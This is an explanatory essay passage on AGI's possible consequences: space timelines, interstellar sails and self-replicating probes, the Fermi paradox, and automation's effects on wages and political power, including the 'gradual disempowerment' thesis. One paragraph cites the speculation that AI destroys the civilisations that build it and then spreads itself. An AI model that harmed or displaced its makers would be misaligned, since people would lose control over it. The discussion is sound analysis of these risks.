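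Musk's timetables have often been wrong. In 2017 he aimed to land cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and people in 2024, and SpaceX has yet to land anything there. Mother Jones reports that Tesla's lawyers defended his exaggerations as "corporate puffery" in a recent case brought by American financial regulators. He also has a financial interest in the vision. According to Clubic, his SpaceX pay package depends on the company reaching a $7.5 trillion valuation and establishing a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars.

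His companies have nevertheless achieved some things that many people doubted. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch in December 2015, and in 2025 the rocket flew 165 times. If Starship took as long to reach that pace after its first catch, it would do so in 2036. An industry that needed such frequent flights to get started would begin about six years later than Holz assumes, and all his later dates would be delayed by the same amount.

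## Reaching other stars and galaxies

The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away. AGI could change how a spacecraft gets the energy to travel there, how much mass has to make the trip, and what the spacecraft does on arrival. It could not make the spacecraft travel faster than light or reduce the kinetic energy that each kilogram has at a given speed.

### Distance and energy

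Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is moving away from the Sun at 17 kilometres a second. At that speed it would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima. A probe travelling at a fifth of the speed of light would take 21 years, and its first pictures would take another 4.25 years to reach Earth.

The energy of motion of a fast object is:

E = (γ − 1) m c², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

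Here m is the object's mass, v its speed and c the speed of light. At a fifth of light speed, γ is 1.0206, so one kilogram has about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy, which is roughly what humanity uses in a minute and a half. A ship of 1,000 tonnes, a little over twice the mass of the International Space Station, would have as much as humanity uses in about three years, not counting losses or the energy needed to stop.

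Going faster helps less and less. At 99% of light speed the trip would take 4.3 years instead of 21, but each kilogram would need about 300 times as much energy.

### Rockets

A rocket throws propellant backwards, and most of its early propellant goes into accelerating the propellant it will burn later. The rocket equation describes the result:

Δv = v_e × ln(M₀ / M₁)

Δv is the change in speed, v_e the exhaust speed, M₀ the starting mass and M₁ the mass when the propellant is gone. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, which is close to the best any chemical fuel can do, according to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026). Reaching a tenth of light speed with that exhaust would take a mass ratio (M₀/M₁) of about e^6,700, a number with some 2,900 digits and far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, around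 10⁸⁰. Better engineering, whether by people or by AGI, cannot get a chemical rocket to that speed.

Nuclear reactions release about ten million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical reactions, but turning that energy into fast exhaust is difficult. In the 1960s NASA tested reactors that heated hydrogen. These would have melted above roughly 3,000 degrees, which limited the exhaust to about 10 kilometres a second. A reactor that let the fragments of split atoms escape directly could produce exhaust at 5,170 kilometres a second. However, the engine would weigh 110 tonnes and produce so little thrust that the trip to Proxima would take a thousand years, on an optimistic estimate.

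Fusion looks better in theory. In the 1970s the British Interplanetary Society designed Daedalus, a rocket of more than 50,000 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel. Lasers would ignite 250 fuel pellets a second for four years, accelerating a 450-tonne payload to 12% of light speed toward a star six light-years away. Bailer-Jones reports that the best laser-fusion experiments so far have released about 10,000 times less energy per pellet than Daedalus would, and fire one or two pellets a day.

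### Light sails

A light sail avoids the limits of the rocket equation because it carries no propellant. A laser on Earth or in orbit shines on a thin reflective sheet, and the light pushes the sheet as it bounces off. The push is weak. Even 100 gigawatts of perfectly reflected light exerts only about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult, but that would accelerate a craft of a few grams at tens of thousands of times Earth's gravity.

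Pushing a sail with a laser wastes a lot of energy, because light reflecting off a slow sail carries most of its energy away. Reaching a fifth of light speed takes more than five times the sail's final kinetic energy. The total is still manageable for very light craft. Bailer-Jones calculates that a ten-gram sail needs about 11 gigawatt-hours to reach 8.5% of light speed.

Power is a harder requirement than energy. The strongest lasers that can run continuously produce about one megawatt and would need well over a year to deliver those 11 gigawatt-hours. Long before then, the sail would be so far away that the beam would be hundreds of kilometres wide and miss it almost entirely. The laser therefore has to deliver the energy within minutes, which requires roughly 100 gigawatts from an array of telescopes about a kilometre across. *Project Setu* (2026), a sail design, uses a laser of that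 power to bring a two-gram probe to a fifth of light speed within 5 to 7 million kilometres, 12 to 19 times the distance to the Moon.

The sail has to stay on the beam the whole way. *Project Setu* warns that an offset of even less than a millimetre between the beam's centre and the sail's centre of mass will make the sail tip and fly out of the light. The sail also has to survive the launch. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) proposes a swarm of sail probes that would endure 10,000 times Earth's gravity, so designers must spread each probe's mass almost perfectly evenly. One candidate material, a very light carbon foam, already exists, but nobody knows whether a thin sheet of it would be strong enough.

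Laboratory work has begun on small parts of the problem. The Brighter Side of News' *Interstellar travel faces steep hurdles* describes two experiments from 2025. Researchers at Caltech measured the push of laser light on a membrane 40 micrometres wide, held by springs, and a team from Brown University and Delft made a reflector 60 millimetres wide and 200 nanometres thick. Cornell engineers have since released small sails from the International Space Station, according to Universe Today's *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*. They tested unfolding the sails and sending data to Earth, but did not push the sails with a laser.

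Heat may be the worst of the remaining problems. *Скорость света на 20%* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a film of molybdenum disulphide and aluminium oxide that weighs less than a gram per square metre, reflects more than half the laser light and absorbs less than 4%. If a ten-square-metre sail absorbed 4% of a 100-gigawatt beam, it would have to reach about 7,700 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to shed the heat, even if it radiated perfectly from both sides. To stay at 1,500 kelvin, it could absorb only about one part in 17,000 of the beam. The film may absorb much less than 4%, and its makers are working on heat resistance. But *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (2026) explains that the patterned mirrors used in one popular type of sail reflect by trapping light inside the membrane, which also increases absorption.

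The best-funded attempt at this was Breakthrough Starshot. In 2016 the billionaire Yuri Milner pledged $100 million towards sending a cloud of tiny probes to Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima. Scientific American reported that only a small fraction of the money ever appeared. In its article *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, the project's director said that it was on hold and that he was trying to pass parts of it to others. The physicist James Benford (2026) argues in *Starshot Is a Success, Part I* that the project never failed. By his account, its first phase aimed to find any obstacles that would rule the idea out and to see whether credible solutions existed, and it did this before the pause in 2024. Both accounts can be true, because a study can succeed by finding no fatal flaw while the laser, the sail and the probe remain unbuilt.

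### Slowing down

A laser-driven sail would have no laser at its destination to slow it down. At a fifth of light speed, it would cover the distance from the Earth to the Moon in about six seconds, so it would have only a few hours for useful observations. Sending the results home would also be difficult. By Bailer-Jones's figures, a 10-watt laser with a one-metre telescope at Proxima would deliver about two photons a second to a ten-metre telescope on Earth. A gram-scale probe would have far less than 10 watts available.

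A rocket can carry fuel for braking, but this greatly increases its starting mass. Stopping takes the same change in speed as starting, and the rocket must also accelerate its braking fuel on the way out, so the required mass ratio (fueled mass divided by empty mass) is squared. With the exhaust speed planned for Daedalus, about 3.3% of light speed, a rocket needs a mass ratio of 21 to reach a tenth of light speed and about 430 to reach it and stop again.

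Some designs would brake without fuel by pushing against the thin gas between the stars. A magnetic sail is a superconducting loop whose field pushes against charged particles, and an electric sail does the same with a grid of charged wires. Both would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, even if made from materials that do not exist yet. They could help slow a heavy nuclear rocket but are too heavy for a sail probe weighing a few grams. These small probes are the cheapest, but they cannot stop and so cannot build anything at their destination.

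### Self-replicating probes

The mathematician John von Neumann, whose growth calculation Binder applied to industry, also worked out how a machine could copy itself. Such a machine needs a constructor that follows instructions and a copier that duplicates them. It first follows its instructions to build a new machine, then copies them into that machine without acting on them. Without that copy, the new machine could not reproduce. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, both following its instructions and copying them.

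In 1980 Robert Freitas turned this into a spacecraft design based on Daedalus. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes the part that would copy itself as a 500-tonne, fusion-powered machine needing only basic AI. It would take 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. If the number of probes doubled every 500 years, 38 doublings, or 19,000 years, would yield one for each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars. Crossing the galaxy at a tenth of light speed takes about a million years, so nearly all the time would be spent travelling.

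In 1975, Michael Hart estimated that a civilisation moving at a tenth of light speed could spread through the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The physicist Frank Tipler considered machines instead of colonists. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) quotes his description of the probe as "a self-replicating universal constructor with intelligence comparable to the human level", which is close to what people now call AGI in a body. He estimated that such probes would fill the galaxy in around 200 million years, only about 2% of its age. Since no such machines are here, Tipler concluded that no other intelligent species exists.

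Carl Sagan and William Newman answered that the argument leads to an implausible conclusion. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports their calculation that a single probe, multiplying exponentially, could turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies of itself within 2 million years. They reasoned that any species clever enough to build such a probe would see the danger and refrain. The calculation overstates the danger, because most of the galaxy's ordinary matter is hot hydrogen inside stars, which a probe could hardly mine. A builder could also limit each probe to a few copies. And their reply fails if even one civilisation builds such probes.

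Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations might build hunters to destroy other people's probes. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, by the astronomer David Kipping (2026), cites later modelling in which hunters did not reduce the number of probes by much.

Newer designs for self-replicating probes rely on 3D printing. Alex Ellery, an engineer whose work Centauri Dreams describes, has printed electric motors that could in principle be made from material found around any star, and has proposed a way to print simple neural-network circuits. He calls self-replicating probes imminent. A related paper, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), describes large ones as within humanity's immediate abilities.

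"Imminent" seems far too strong. The lunar industry discussed earlier could import its chips for decades, but a probe at another star has no supplier, so it needs full closure from the start or enough spare chips for all its copies. Printed circuits would probably be far too crude to run an AGI. One reader of Centauri Dreams also worried that each generation of copies might be slightly worse than the last. Error-correcting codes can keep the instructions accurate for a very long time, but keeping the tools accurate is harder, because a worn machine makes worse parts unless the probe has a reliable standard to measure them against.

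### Eternity in six hours

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what it would take to send a self-copying machine to every galaxy that a spacecraft can still reach. They assume that people can eventually reproduce anything found in nature, including self-copying and intelligence, and that machines can do any task that people can. The second assumption amounts to AGI with capable robots. Their plan has five steps.

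1. Robots build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet. A tenth of the energy throws material into space and the rest goes on processing or is lost. Half the material becomes new solar collectors, which beam power back to Mercury after a five-year delay.
2. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors in orbit around a star. It would have about four kilograms of material per square metre, enough for half a millimetre of iron.
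3. The swarm powers coilguns, long tracks of electromagnets that fling the probes out. The launcher stays behind, so the probes carry fuel only for stopping.
4. Each probe consists of a 30-gram replicator and a rocket to slow it down. The model for the replicator is an acorn, a solar-powered machine of a few grams that builds a large structure and then more acorns.
5. A replicator that arrives builds its own swarm and launches probes to the stars of its new galaxy.

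Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the first two steps would take 31 years, with most of the planet disappearing in the last four. In that time, the collecting area would have to double about 55 times, or about once every seven months.

Their plan sends machines directly from the Solar System to every target, whereas most earlier writers imagined short hops, with a colony at each stop preparing the next launch. Nearly every reachable star is then only two or three generations of machines away from Earth, so copying errors have little chance to build up.

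Faster probes can reach more galaxies, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the most distant ones permanently out of reach. The table gives the paper's results for three kinds of braking rocket. The last column is for a replicator as heavy as Freitas's.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Time the swarm needs to power all launches | The same with a 500-tonne replicator |
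|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title are for the fusion version, and assume collectors that turn a third of the Sun's light into useful power and launchers that waste half of that power. The energy collected in that time is a small amount only for a civilisation that already has a Dyson swarm, since it would supply humanity at its present rate of use for more than four billion years.

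### Testing the assumptions

The schedule for dismantling Mercury does not account for most of the heat problem. The paper mentions that cooling the core might be difficult, but heat would limit the whole operation. Even if the launchers' waste heat equaled only a tenth of the energy spent on lifting, removing most of the planet in four years would heat its surface to about 4,000°C and melt the mining machines. Keeping the surface near 700°C would stretch the work to more than a thousand years, unless the machines could shed the heat through enormous radiators. This affects the conclusion less than the schedule, because the plan does not need the whole planet. A swarm a thousandth of the size could power the fusion launches in about eight months.

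Replication is the least certain part. An acorn grows in soil, with air, water and mild temperatures, and does not have to refine metal or make computer chips. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore treat Freitas's 500 tonnes as an upper limit and show that the launches would still take less than 12,000 years. However, their calculation covers only energy. Braking a 500-tonne replicator from half of light speed would take so much fuel that the whole fleet would need roughly 40,000 times the uranium that the paper estimates Mercury contains. Replicators this heavy would rule out fission for a programme of this size. Jupiter has plenty of deuterium for a fusion version, but the programme would then need a gas giant as well as Mercury.

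The starting mass of a probe that must brake from high speed depends very strongly on its rocket's exhaust speed. The paper assumes about 4% of light speed for its fission probe, which would then start at 31 tonnes, before rounding, to deliver 30 grams. At half that exhaust speed, it would start at about 31 million tonnes. With the exhaust speed of the fission rocket Bailer-Jones describes, it would start at about 2 billion tonnes, and that rocket's engine alone weighs 110 tonnes. The paper leaves out magnetic sails and other ways of slowing down without fuel, which could make up some of the difference.

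Dust is a greater danger on longer journeys and to wider probes. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. Assuming that each probe has a cross-section of only one square centimetre, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes are needed for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and they round this up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust and the probe's cross-section, so ten times as much dust would increase it from 31 to several hundred trillion. They call dust and rocket efficiency the weakest points of their design.

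The paper's assumed cross-section of one square centimetre is too small for its heavier probes. A 35-tonne probe that thin would be about 18 kilometres long, even if it were solid uranium. With a cross-section of 100 square centimetres, it would be a more plausible 180 metres long, but the paper's formula would then require around 150 probes for each of the farthest galaxies instead of two at half the speed of light. That is still feasible, but at 80% of light speed the same change would require tens of trillions of probes per galaxy.

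Every part of a probe also has to work after millions or billions of years of travel. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe at half of light speed would take 5 million years to arrive. The oldest spacecraft still operating, the two Voyagers, are nearly 50 years old and close to running out of power. The paper's fusion rocket burns tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, so none would be left when the probe needed to brake. It would have to make fresh tritium on arrival or use another fuel. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, but most of it would decay before the probe reached the farthest targets. An antimatter probe would have to keep its fuel from touching the tank for billions of years.

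These problems make the intergalactic plan much less secure than its small energy figures suggest, but they matter less for a slow spread through our own galaxy. A craft accelerated to 5% of light speed by a fixed launcher could stop using the exhaust planned for Daedalus, with a mass ratio of about 4.5. Simulations reported by Bailer-Jones suggest that about a centimetre of graphite or quartz would protect a probe from all but the largest grains at 5% to 10% of light speed, though nobody has tested this in a laboratory. A square centimetre of that shield weighs about two grams, as much as an entire Starshot-type probe.

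### What AGI adds

Removing the crew matters more for interstellar travel than for a trip to Mars. People need food, air and a way to pass the decades, and they cannot survive more than a few times Earth's gravity for long. A ship accelerating at one gravity would take 71 days to reach a fifth of light speed, and by then it would be 1,200 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. No laser of the size in these plans could keep its beam on the ship over that distance.

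The ability to make decisions on board would also be valuable, since advice from Earth would arrive years too late. A replicator would have to find ore in unsurveyed places and repair tools that nobody could replace.

The lightest probes cannot carry an AGI. Bailer-Jones notes that small nuclear batteries weighing many grams produce less than a thousandth of a watt, far too little for a brain or an AI chip. Sending AGI to another star would take a craft weighing kilograms or tonnes, which would face the energy and braking problems that gram-scale sails avoid. It could stay in a low-power mode on the way and run on starlight once it had stopped.

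AGI could probably help most before launch. A laser-driven sail needs a film that reflects nearly all the laser light and absorbs almost none. Researchers can search many possible materials and patterns, checking candidates by simulation and in small laboratory tests. Keeping the sail centred on its beam is a control problem that AI might solve well. Testing whether a machine still works after 40 years is slower. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat and radiation, but such tests can miss failures that appear only with time.

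### Star travel by 2030

Hassabis's date for the start of star travel depends heavily on what counts as a start. The start could be 2012, when Voyager 1 left the region dominated by the Sun's particles, or 2016, when the Starshot research programme began, though it later stopped.

Launching a probe that could reach another star within a human lifetime is a stricter test. A 100-gigawatt laser array would have about 100,000 times the power of today's strongest long-running lasers, which is nearly 17 doublings. Binder's central estimate for a fully automated economy with better production methods is a doubling every four to eight months. If laser output grew at that rate from 2030, the array would be ready between about 2035 and 2041, and the first pictures of Proxima's planets would arrive in the 2060s. This estimate is rough, since a government could speed up the work by converting other factories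 to make lasers. It also assumes that AGI and capable robots exist in 2030, that the sail works, and that someone pays for and permits a laser that could also be used as a weapon.

That probe would carry no people and would fly past Proxima without stopping. People would travel later, and settling the whole galaxy would take at least about 75,000 years, because its far edge is roughly 75,000 light-years from Earth and nothing can travel faster than light.

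### The Fermi paradox

If spreading between the stars were easy for a civilisation with AGI, others might have done it long ago. Over lunch at Los Alamos in the 1950s, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The conflict between the huge number of places where life could have started and the absence of any sign of it beyond Earth is now called the Fermi paradox.

If travel between galaxies is easy, the absence of visitors is more puzzling, because they could have come from more places. Armstrong and Sandberg count 2.6 million galaxies from which probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us if they had left 2 billion years ago. For probes travelling at 99% of light speed that left 5 billion years ago, the number is 388 million.

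Kipping asks how rare launches would have to be to leave us alone. In his model, waves of self-spreading machines start at random in different galaxies and move outward at a fixed speed. The share of the universe that they have filled is:

f = 1 − e^(−X)

X is the average number of waves that would have reached a given galaxy by now, and it rises in proportion to the number of launches. The universe is half full when X is 0.69 and 99.9% full when X is 6.9, so going from half full to almost completely full takes ten times as many launches. With waves travelling at a tenth of light speed and the first launches 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched a wave. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough.

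For simplicity, the model assumes that its waves never fail or stop, and that no new observers arise in a region after machines have filled it. If the dust, braking and reliability problems stop most probes between galaxies, the model overestimates how fast and reliable the waves are, so the silence would be weaker evidence of how many civilisations tried.

We see no sign of other civilizations, but it is hard to know whether that is because life is rare or because interstellar expansion is difficult. Suppose, using invented odds, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that life is so rare that we would be alone anyway and, independently, a 50% chance that interstellar expansion is practically impossible. Seeing nobody rules out only the case in which life is common and expansion is easy, so the chance that expansion is impossible rises from 50% to 67%. If the person had started 90% sure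 that life was rare, it would rise only to 53%. The Fermi paradox is therefore evidence against easy expansion, but weak evidence for anyone who already suspects that intelligent life is very uncommon.

Intelligent life may be rare because it may require several unlikely evolutionary steps in a row. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord have argued that scientists know so little about the chances of each step that nobody should be surprised if humanity is alone in the observable universe.

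Expanding civilisations may also exist but have started too recently for us to see them. Light from a civilisation a billion light-years away takes a billion years to reach us. If its machines travelled at 99% of light speed, they would arrive only about 10 million years after the first light from their launch, so almost any observer who looked before the machines arrived would see nothing. Robin Hanson and colleagues modelled such fast expanders, which they call "grabby aliens". Kipping objects that the model rests on the disputed idea that evolution has to pass through a few hard steps. The explanation also works much less well for slower machines, because at half of light speed they would arrive a billion years after that first light.

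Astronomers have used an infrared survey to look for galaxies in which a civilisation had captured much of the starlight and given it off again as heat, and they found no obvious cases. This is good evidence against old Type III civilisations in the galaxies surveyed, but the survey could not have detected a few small probes.

Observers like us can arise only where machines have not already taken over, so we would find ourselves in an empty region even if most of the universe were full. Our existence is therefore weak evidence about how full it is. Kipping also considers a more controversial rule, which gives more weight to universes with many observers. A universe with few civilisations has few observers, and so does one with many, because machines fill it before many observers can arise. Under that rule the most likely universe is about 63% full. Philosophers disagree about which rule is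 right, and the choice affects what we can infer from seeing no sign of other civilisations.

In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that we may not have found other civilisations because most do not survive AI. But an AI that destroyed its makers could go on to spread by itself, so *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* asks where all the machines are. Garrett's explanation works only if the AI usually perishes too or, as the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio have proposed, has no drive to expand.

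### Quiet expansion

Ivliev (2026) argues in the preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a civilisation would want copies of its knowledge and its species' genomes near other stars, in case of disaster at home. Once it had self-extending, AI-run industry off its planet, sending these backups would take so few resources that some civilisations would be bound to do it. The machines they sent would be small, slow and mostly dormant, so we would not notice them from a distance.

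His example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed. Reaching that speed takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, the energy the Sun delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. The probe would take about 425 years to reach Proxima. Each successful probe would build two or three more from local material, and within a few million years there would be between a million and a billion probes.

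The estimate includes the energy needed to launch the probe but not a way to stop it. Chemical rockets cannot slow a probe even from 1% of light speed. Nuclear engines and magnetic sails could, but they weigh tonnes. A 10-kilogram probe that stops and builds copies of itself therefore needs a kind of engine that nobody has designed.

Ivliev argues that backups are worth making when pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation without backups, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the cost of the backups. If c is tiny, almost any civilisation that cares about survival should make them. The condition omits the chance that a backup works. If a probe had one chance in a billion of rebuilding anything useful, its expected benefit would be a billion times smaller than the condition assumes, and a civilisation might sensibly spend the energy on safety at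 home.

Ivliev infers from the absence of such probes that no old civilisation within reach of us ever developed industry of this kind. But the harder the probes are to detect, the weaker the evidence that they are absent. He accepts that they could be present but too small to detect, and prefers the explanation that such civilisations are rare because it does not require every civilisation to hide or hold back.

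He also says that humanity has no system off Earth that can repair or copy itself without supplies, no AI that can run a distant facility for decades, and no way to launch a probe to another star. He guesses that all this is 50 to 200 years away, though he says nobody can estimate it with confidence. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* notes that he is an economist by training who founded environmental consultancies. His range is more cautious than Hassabis's date, but neither comes from an engineering study.

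People could check part of this argument without building a starship. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) points out that much of the Solar System remains unsearched, and that AI models have already identified human-made debris in orbital images of the Moon. The same models could look for objects that no human mission left there. Finding one would prove that interstellar probes can work, but the search would miss a 10-kilogram machine under a few centimetres of dust.

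## How work, income and political power could change

Companies need workers, and customers who earn enough to buy their products, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that pay has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. If AGI led to full automation, it would end this dependence on people and remove one of the main reasons that companies and governments have had to consider what people want.

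### When wages rise and when they fall

Automation takes tasks away from people, but it also makes the economy more productive, which makes the remaining tasks more valuable. So far, the second effect has usually been larger in the long run. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine when that would change. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them and assume that machines take over harder and harder ones. They also assume that tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in the bottleneck formula.

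In their model, pay depends on how fast automation advances compared with how fast machines are built. The economy starts with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of machinery per worker. If machines suddenly became able to do 82% of tasks, before anyone had built more of them, there would be as many units of machinery per automated task as workers per remaining task. A worker would then earn no more than the rent on one unit of machinery, and the model's formula puts pay at a little over a third of its starting level. If automation went further, displaced workers would have to compete with machines for tasks that machines can do.

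| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise about as fast as output, roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
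| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks at once, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 as machines become plentiful |

Fast automation does not have to hurt workers if there are always tasks left that machines cannot do. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, pay grows by 18% a year if machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If automation is faster than that, investors cannot build machines quickly enough to keep workers scarce, and pay grows more slowly. It grows by 12% a year if machines take over 12% of the remaining tasks each year, and eventually collapses if they take over more than 18%. If machines can do every task, pay collapses however much people save.

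The fixed supply of land and minerals worsens the outlook for workers. When Korinek and Suh assume that such resources receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even in their business-as-usual scenario, and collapse after 25. Automating research could improve the outlook, because faster technological progress could raise wages.

Governments could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and find that enough such jobs would keep wages growing. In one simulation, a government starts holding back automation in year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario. Wages keep rising instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it otherwise could have. A government under pressure from richer neighbours might find this policy hard to maintain.

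### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo argues that once machines could replicate all work, nobody would earn more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Suppose the computing that replicated an accountant rented for $5 an hour. An employer would have no reason to pay an accountant $6. Wages would not fall to zero, because an hour of human work would still free some computing for other uses. But they would stop rising with output, and labour's share of income would shrink towards zero.

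Income from computing could take more than a decade to match income from human work. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and the human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lower figure for the brain, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the computing capacity of all today's machines. If all work were paid according to the computing needed to do it, machine capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold for the two incomes to match. This would take about 26 years at the pace since 2007, or about 12 if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for AI. It would take longer at the higher figure for the brain.

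Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI, but his economy before AGI has no machines. In his proof, some workers move to a zone without AGI and produce as people did before. They would earn their old wages there, so the rest of the economy must pay at least as much to keep them. Restrepo adds that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy. His result is consistent with Korinek and Suh's. Their economy starts with plenty of machines, which are a large part of why its workers earn so much, and when wages collapse, they fall to exactly what workers would earn without machines. Workers would do better than people without machines, but they could do much worse than today.

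Wages during the transition to full automation also depend on what limits its pace. If computing is scarce, Restrepo expects machines to take over gradually and total wages to rise during the transition. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough could very quickly wipe out the value of a skill, while people with skills that AI still lacked would earn a large premium.

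### Who owns the machines

A collapse in wages need not make people poor. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the machines. It loses most of its wages but becomes far richer, because the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. Real households own very different amounts, and someone with no savings would lose wages without sharing in the gains.

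Redistribution could make up for this without very high taxes. If output grew tenfold, a 10% tax on all income, shared equally, would give each person an amount equal to today's output per person. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. O'Neill and colleagues also favour a universal income, along with a wealth tax, and quote Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI under capitalism "will make a few people much richer and most people poorer". Whether a government would collect the tax and share it out would depend on whether it still had to listen to people without property.

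### States that do not need their citizens

Binder argues that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has helped keep them accountable to the public. Engines made horses unnecessary for ploughing and cavalry, and citizens who supplied neither taxes nor military service could similarly lose their influence over the state. He compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers can ignore the public and often do, and he thinks full automation could put every government in that position.

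Kulveit and colleagues add that soldiers and police can refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed within days. Machines built to obey might not refuse such orders. Civil servants and judges also soften laws when they apply them, and AI could replace much of their work.

The oil comparison has important exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it kept taxing its citizens and put much of the oil money into a public fund. Diamonds have paid for a large part of Botswana's government, but the country has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed throughout. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil is to blame for weak democracy elsewhere. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo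 followed countries over many decades and did not find that growing oil income made those countries less democratic.

These cases suggest that good institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives, but they are weaker evidence about full automation because Norway still needs workers, officials and conscripts. Pensioners may be a better counterexample. Most neither work nor fight, yet they do well in many democracies because they vote. But they also have working children and friends who would object if the state abandoned them, and nobody would have that kind of backing after full automation.

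### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to all of society. In their scenario, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even though no AI system plots against them. Companies that insist on human approval lose business to companies that let AI decide. Students and employers stop investing in skills that AI will soon supply, which makes people easier to replace. Governments hand work to AI because rival governments do.

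The paper's most original argument is about culture. Ideas have always spread through people, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, so an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not be able to correct an unhealthy one. If AI destroyed jobs, the state could tax AI companies and support everyone, but citizens would then depend on the state just when the state stopped depending on them, and companies could meanwhile use their new wealth to lobby. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* compares this kind of solution to a shell game, because it only moves the problem to another institution that is also losing its need for people.

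The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little power. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which by some measures are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. They think either outcome could be irreversible, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

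The most detailed criticism is a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, whose author asks why AI systems would own anything. If they earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. The owners would also be the main customers, so companies would still have to make things that people want. On this view, most people might well lose power, but to a few rich and powerful humans rather than machines. The author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

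This seems right about who would be left with power, but it offers little comfort to everyone else. It also depends on people continuing to own assets and control them. An investor who lets AI choose every investment, and cannot follow its reasons, has little real control. *Also very rough response*, a reply to the notes, questions whether ordinary people could buy a share of the whole economy. Index funds, for instance, mostly hold publicly listed companies, so they would miss growth in private ones.

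Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects that people were never in control and that AI systems are unlikely to collude against them. It argues that American and Chinese systems would have little reason to cooperate, and predicts "checks and balances forever". But Kulveit and colleagues do not assume collusion, because a thousand companies could each replace their own staff without any agreement. The objection about control is stronger. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* makes a related point, that the disempowerment argument depends on how well institutions serve people now. If institutions serve people badly, people have less to lose but also less ability to correct mistakes.

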